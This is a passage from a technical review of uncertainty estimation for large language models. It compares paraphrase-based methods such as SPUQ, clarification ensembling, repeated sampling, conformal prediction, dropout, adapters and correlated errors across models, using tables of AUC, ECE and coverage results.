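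| Are antibiotics necessary for an adult with a cold? | 0.05 | no |
| Could an adult with a cold need antibiotics? | 0.95 | yes |
| Is it possible that an adult with a cold needs antibiotics? | 0.95 | yes |
| Mean | 0.41 | |

The last two versions ask whether something can ever happen, and the answer is yes, since a person with a cold may also have a bacterial infection. The model answers all five questions correctly, with 95 percent confidence each time, but the mean gives "no" a probability of only 0.59. If a third version had changed the question in the same way, the mean for "yes" would be 0.59 and the averaged answer to the original question would be wrong.

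The entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.68, and 0.48 of that comes from disagreement between the versions. This disagreement usually counts as epistemic uncertainty, although the model was able to answer every question correctly.

### SPUQ

In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe an early method of this kind, and their main example contains similar drift. They asked GPT-3 whether the rapper Jay-Z will reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar. The correct answer is yes, because Jay-Z is older, but GPT-3 answered "no" with 92 percent probability. It answered "yes" to two of four paraphrases. One paraphrase uses the word "likely" and another uses "possible", which changes the question, but the correct answer is still yes.

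SPUQ keeps the answer to the original question, y₀, and computes its confidence from the answers y_i to the altered questions:

c = Σ_i w_i s(y₀, y_i) / Σ_i w_i

Here s measures how similar two answers are, and w_i measures how similar the altered question is to the original. With equal weights, the confidence in the Jay-Z example is 0.50, because two of the four other answers match. This is a useful warning, but the answer is still "no". The weights reduce the influence of paraphrases with very different wording. They are less likely to do so when "does" becomes "could", because only one word changes, even though the question then means something different.

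Gao and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, on four sets of questions. SPUQ lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 30 to 70 percent, depending on the model and the questions. When summarizing news articles, GPT-3 had an ECE of 0.393 with repeated sampling of the unchanged prompt and 0.214 with SPUQ. Most of the benefit came from the first five altered inputs.

Paraphrasing may not explain all of SPUQ's improvement. SPUQ can also raise the sampling temperature, the number that divides the logits before the model draws each word. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, so they agree less often, which lowers an overconfident model's confidence even when the question is unchanged. Gao and colleagues chose the temperature and the type of alteration using 30 labelled examples, and found that both contributed. They did not test whether settings chosen on one kind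 of question still work on another, so the study has no result under distribution shift.

### More wordings or more runs?

*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of paraphrasing from that of extra computation. The researchers fixed the number of answers per question at 6 or 12 and varied how many paraphrases of the question the answers came from. To measure uncertainty, they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then added up the variances of those numbers across answers.

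The table shows the AUC for using uncertainty to distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, and Natural Questions contains questions people typed into a search engine.

| Model and questions | Answers | One wording | Six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 6 | 0.790 | 0.849 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 12 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 6 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
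| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 12 | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 Chat, TriviaQA | 12 | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 Chat, Natural Questions | 12 | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 Base, TriviaQA | 12 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 Base, Natural Questions | 12 | 0.778 | 0.779 |

On both sets of questions, sampling one answer to each of six wordings separated GPT-3.5's right answers from its wrong ones slightly better than sampling twelve answers to one wording. Paraphrasing did not lower accuracy, whereas raising the sampling temperature improved the AUC but lowered accuracy.

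Cox and colleagues call this an improvement in calibration, but the AUC measures only ranking. Halving every confidence value would leave it unchanged.

Paraphrasing hardly helped Llama 2 Base, the version before training for conversation. Cox and colleagues split the variance of the answers into variance within each wording and variance between wordings. If a model ignores wording, about 1/n of the variance should still be between wordings, where n is the number of answers per wording, because small samples differ by chance. With two wordings and six answers each, that baseline is 17 percent. On TriviaQA, the share between wordings was 34 percent for the base model and 38 percent for the chat model, so both depend on the wording, the chat model somewhat more. Cox and colleagues suggest that training for conversation makes a model overfit to particular phrasings, though one pair of older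 models is weak evidence for that.

### Clarifications

A question can also be ambiguous, and then different answers may all be right. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example "Who is the president of this country?" A second language model writes several clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US", and the main model answers the question with each one attached. The entropy of the averaged answer splits into disagreement and average remaining uncertainty, as it does for a deep ensemble, but the names are swapped. Hou and colleagues call the disagreement aleatoric, because it comes from an ambiguous question and training would not remove it. Cox and colleagues call the disagreement between paraphrases epistemic. Both names can be reasonable, but only if the rewriting model preserves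 the question's meaning, since a paraphrase that adds a detail is really a clarification.

Hou and colleagues tested whether the disagreement reveals ambiguous inputs. AmbigQA contains ambiguous and clear questions, and AmbigInst contains ambiguous and clear instructions. The table gives the AUC for telling them apart:

| Measure | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of repeated answers to the original input | 0.549 | 0.660 |
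| Disagreement across clarifications written by a model | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Disagreement across the datasets' own clarifications | 0.898 | 0.967 |

The difference between the last two rows comes from the clarifications, so the rewriting model limits how well the method works. Many ambiguities in AmbigQA are so subtle that a person would notice them only after reading an encyclopedia article.

Averaging the clarified answers is rarely appropriate. If a question about a president could refer to any of five countries, an even mixture of the five answers is not useful. Hou and colleagues propose showing the clarifications to the user, who can pick the intended one.

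Ordinary rephrasings were also used to detect wrong answers. On Natural Questions, the AUC was 0.723, compared with 0.638 for repeated sampling and 0.704 for asking the model how confident it was. On school mathematics problems, it was 0.897, compared with 0.882 and 0.581 for the same two methods. Each test had only 200 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Repeated sampling of the same prompt

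Repeated sampling sends the same prompt several times to a model with fixed weights, so the answers differ only because the model draws its words at random. Self-consistency takes a majority vote over the answers. Semantic entropy groups them by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups.

Drawing more samples only improves the estimate of the model's own distribution of answers. In the Jay-Z example, GPT-3 gives the wrong answer, "no", 92 percent of the time. The probability that five samples are all "no" is 0.92⁵, or 66 percent, and the semantic entropy is then zero. Paraphrasing the question can expose such an error if it depends on the wording. If the model has learned a falsehood that it repeats for every wording, the answers will still agree.

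A comparison from June 2026 suggests that changing the wording has a modest advantage at best. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested methods that need only the model's text output. They used four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with 500 questions from each of three datasets and usually five answers per question. These are averages over models and datasets:

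| Method | What changes between runs | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | nothing | 0.761 | 0.156 |
| SelfCheckGPT (checks whether other samples support the answer) | nothing | 0.783 | 0.151 |
| SPUQ | the wording | 0.776 | 0.145 |
| Inverse-Entropy (2025) | the wording | 0.756 | 0.120 |
| Probabilities the model states for several answers, averaged | nothing | 0.825 | 0.086 |

SPUQ did better than semantic entropy but slightly worse than SelfCheckGPT on AUC. Inverse-Entropy, which compares the changes in the questions with the changes in the answers, had a lower AUC and a better ECE. The ECE values are less comparable because Wang and Zhang first had to convert several methods' scores into probabilities. For GPT-5-mini, SPUQ had the highest AUC of the eleven sampling methods on two of the three datasets, so rewording may be more useful for some models than the averages suggest.

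Asking the model for probabilities and averaging them over five runs worked better than either approach. SteerConf, which also asks for a stated confidence but varies the prompt, had nearly the same AUC, at 0.826.

Averaging also produced the underconfidence seen with calibrated image classifiers. GPT-5-mini answered 95.6 percent of the conversational questions in CoQA correctly in a single run that included reasoning and a stated confidence, and its ECE was only 0.010. Combining five such runs raised the ECE to 0.108, because a few inconsistent answers lowered the model's confidence even though it was nearly always right.

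Wang and Zhang, like Hou and colleagues and Cox and colleagues, did not compare familiar questions with shifted ones. This comparison is harder with language models than with images because the companies behind many language models do not publish the training text, so outsiders cannot tell which questions are unfamiliar.

### Rewording only the test questions

In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) created a known shift between calibration and testing. They calibrated conformal prediction sets on human-written multiple-choice questions, with a target coverage of 90 percent, then had a language model reword only the test questions.

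They compared one run on the reworded question with an average over six further paraphrases of it. In some tests they also replaced the language model's own probabilities with those of a small classifier, which they trained on the model's internal features using labelled questions and paraphrases. These are averages for Qwen3-8B over five datasets, with six possible answers per question:

| Probabilities from | Accuracy | Coverage | Answers per set |
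|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, one wording | 65.7% | 91.4% | 2.89 |
| Language model, mean of six | 65.5% | 86.1% | 2.04 |
| Trained classifier, one wording | 80.4% | 90.0% | 1.36 |
| Trained classifier, mean of six | 80.3% | 89.8% | 1.33 |

Averaging the model's own probabilities across wordings made the prediction sets smaller but pushed coverage well below the target, and it did not improve accuracy. Part of the difference in coverage came from one dataset, where the single-wording sets contained nearly all six answers and covered 99 percent of questions, which raised their average. With a logarithmic version of the score, which avoids this problem, coverage was 89.6 percent for one wording and 86.9 percent for the mean. When Xin and colleagues reworded the calibration questions as well, the mean had 90.1 percent coverage, so the loss came from the mismatch between calibration and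 test questions.

Their theory helps explain this. The calibration scores come from paraphrases of the original questions, while the test scores come from paraphrases of paraphrases. If rewording a question twice produces the same distribution of texts as rewording it once, the coverage guarantee holds. Otherwise, the possible loss of coverage depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If this distance is ε on average, coverage can fall below its target by up to mε, where m is the number of paraphrases averaged. With six paraphrases and an ε of 0.01, coverage can fall up to 6 percentage points below its target.

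The trained classifier kept its coverage with the same paraphrases, presumably because its probabilities depend less on wording. It also accounted for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy and set size. Averaging the classifier's output made the sets only 2 percent smaller, but it reduced the number of answers that entered or left a set after rewording by 16 percent. The classifier needs access to the model's internals and thousands of labelled questions, so a user who can see only the text output can't use this version of the method.

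This tests covariate shift, but the shift is mild. A language model reworded the questions, and their topics and correct answers stayed the same.

### Dropout and adapters

Monte Carlo dropout can vary the weights of a language model if the user has access to them. Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, tested it in BERT, an older kind of language model that classifies text but does not write it. Their method also changes attention, the mechanism by which the representation of each word draws on the other words. Attention computes a score a_ij for how much word i should use word j, and a softmax turns these scores into weights. UAT-LITE measures how much the numbers that represent a word vary from one dropout pattern to the next, calls this U, and shrinks the scores:

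ã_ij = a_ij · exp(−λ U_i)

The constant λ sets the strength. In this default version, the factor depends only on word i and is the same for every word j, so word i spreads its attention more evenly over all words, stable or not. This differs from Hossain and colleagues' description of the method as reducing the influence of unstable words. Another version uses U_j and does target the unstable words, but it sharply reduced accuracy on one dataset.

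The first column of numbers averages results over three datasets of ordinary test data. The other columns are for MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Its shifted test set contains kinds of text absent from the training data.

| Method | Mean ECE | MNLI, familiar: ECE | MNLI, shifted: ECE | Shifted: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 0.107 | 0.081 | 0.056 | 74.6% |
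| Temperature scaling | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 74.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 runs | 0.089 | 0.059 | 0.033 | 74.0% |
| UAT-LITE, 10 runs | 0.096 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 74.0% |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 0.038 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 73.9% |

Plain dropout had a lower ECE than UAT-LITE in every column, and temperature scaling had a far lower ECE than both. A deep ensemble of five networks had the same mean ECE as dropout, 0.089. The abstract reports that UAT-LITE reduced ECE by about 20 percent on average, but the mean in the table fell by only 10 percent. On a dataset of film reviews, the ECE rose from 0.053 to 0.061.

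The MNLI shift does not seem to make the task harder, since a single run was more accurate on the new kinds of text (74.6 percent) than on the familiar ones (71.6 percent). Hossain and colleagues also tested HANS, which contains sentences built to defeat simple shortcuts such as counting shared words. UAT-LITE was more accurate than a single run on HANS, so it may help somewhat when the model relies on a misleading cue. Ten runs took 22.7 times as long as one, while temperature scaling took almost no extra time.

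Dropout can also produce varied attempts at a problem. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies it to small models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. On school mathematics problems, a model with a billion weights was right 44.5 percent of the time without dropout, and at least one of 16 dropout runs was right for 64.9 percent of the problems. For a larger model, the figures were 37.5 and 39.7 percent. Like the oracle selection of crops for CLIP, the 16-run figures give an upper limit for choosing among the answers and don't measure the quality of their average.

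For larger models, a user can vary just a small adapter. Instead of changing a weight matrix W, this kind of fine-tuning keeps W fixed and learns two thin matrices whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8 (B has eight columns and A has eight rows) has 65,536, so five adapters need about 2 percent of the storage of W. One can train the adapters from different random starts to form an ensemble, or fit a Laplace approximation around a single trained adapter. Both methods capture uncertainty about what the model learned from the fine-tuning data, but every member shares W, including any errors from pretraining. The dropout results for BERT don't show how well either method would work on shifted text.

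### Different models, same mistakes

Models from different companies don't share weights, but they may still make the same errors, which averaging their predictions would not remove. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Its largest dataset covered 349 models, and another, from the HELM benchmark, covered 71.

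If two models picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. On HELM, two Llama models from Meta agreed on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one builds on the other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly known connection, yet they agreed on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong. Those were about 22 percent of all questions, so someone who trusted the two models whenever they agreed would be misled on more than a fifth of the questions.

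This pair is an extreme case, but models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size generally agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, so choosing the most accurate models for a panel may also select those whose errors overlap most. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) also found systematic correlations between models' wrong answers, strong enough to sort the models into families.

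When models' errors are highly correlated, adding more models can reduce the error of their average only so far. Kohli's panel of nine models was worth about two independent votes. A second model can still be a useful check. Wang and Zhang describe work by Xue and colleagues in which comparing a model's answer with that of another model, even a weaker one, gave information that repeated sampling did not. But the models should probably answer separately. In one system that Wang and Zhang tested, several agents discussed a question before settling on a confidence, and the majority could persuade a correct minority to change its answer.

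Neither *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* nor Bradley's study separates familiar questions from shifted ones, so it is unclear whether models' mistakes become more alike on unfamiliar material, where someone using a panel of models would most need the mistakes to differ.
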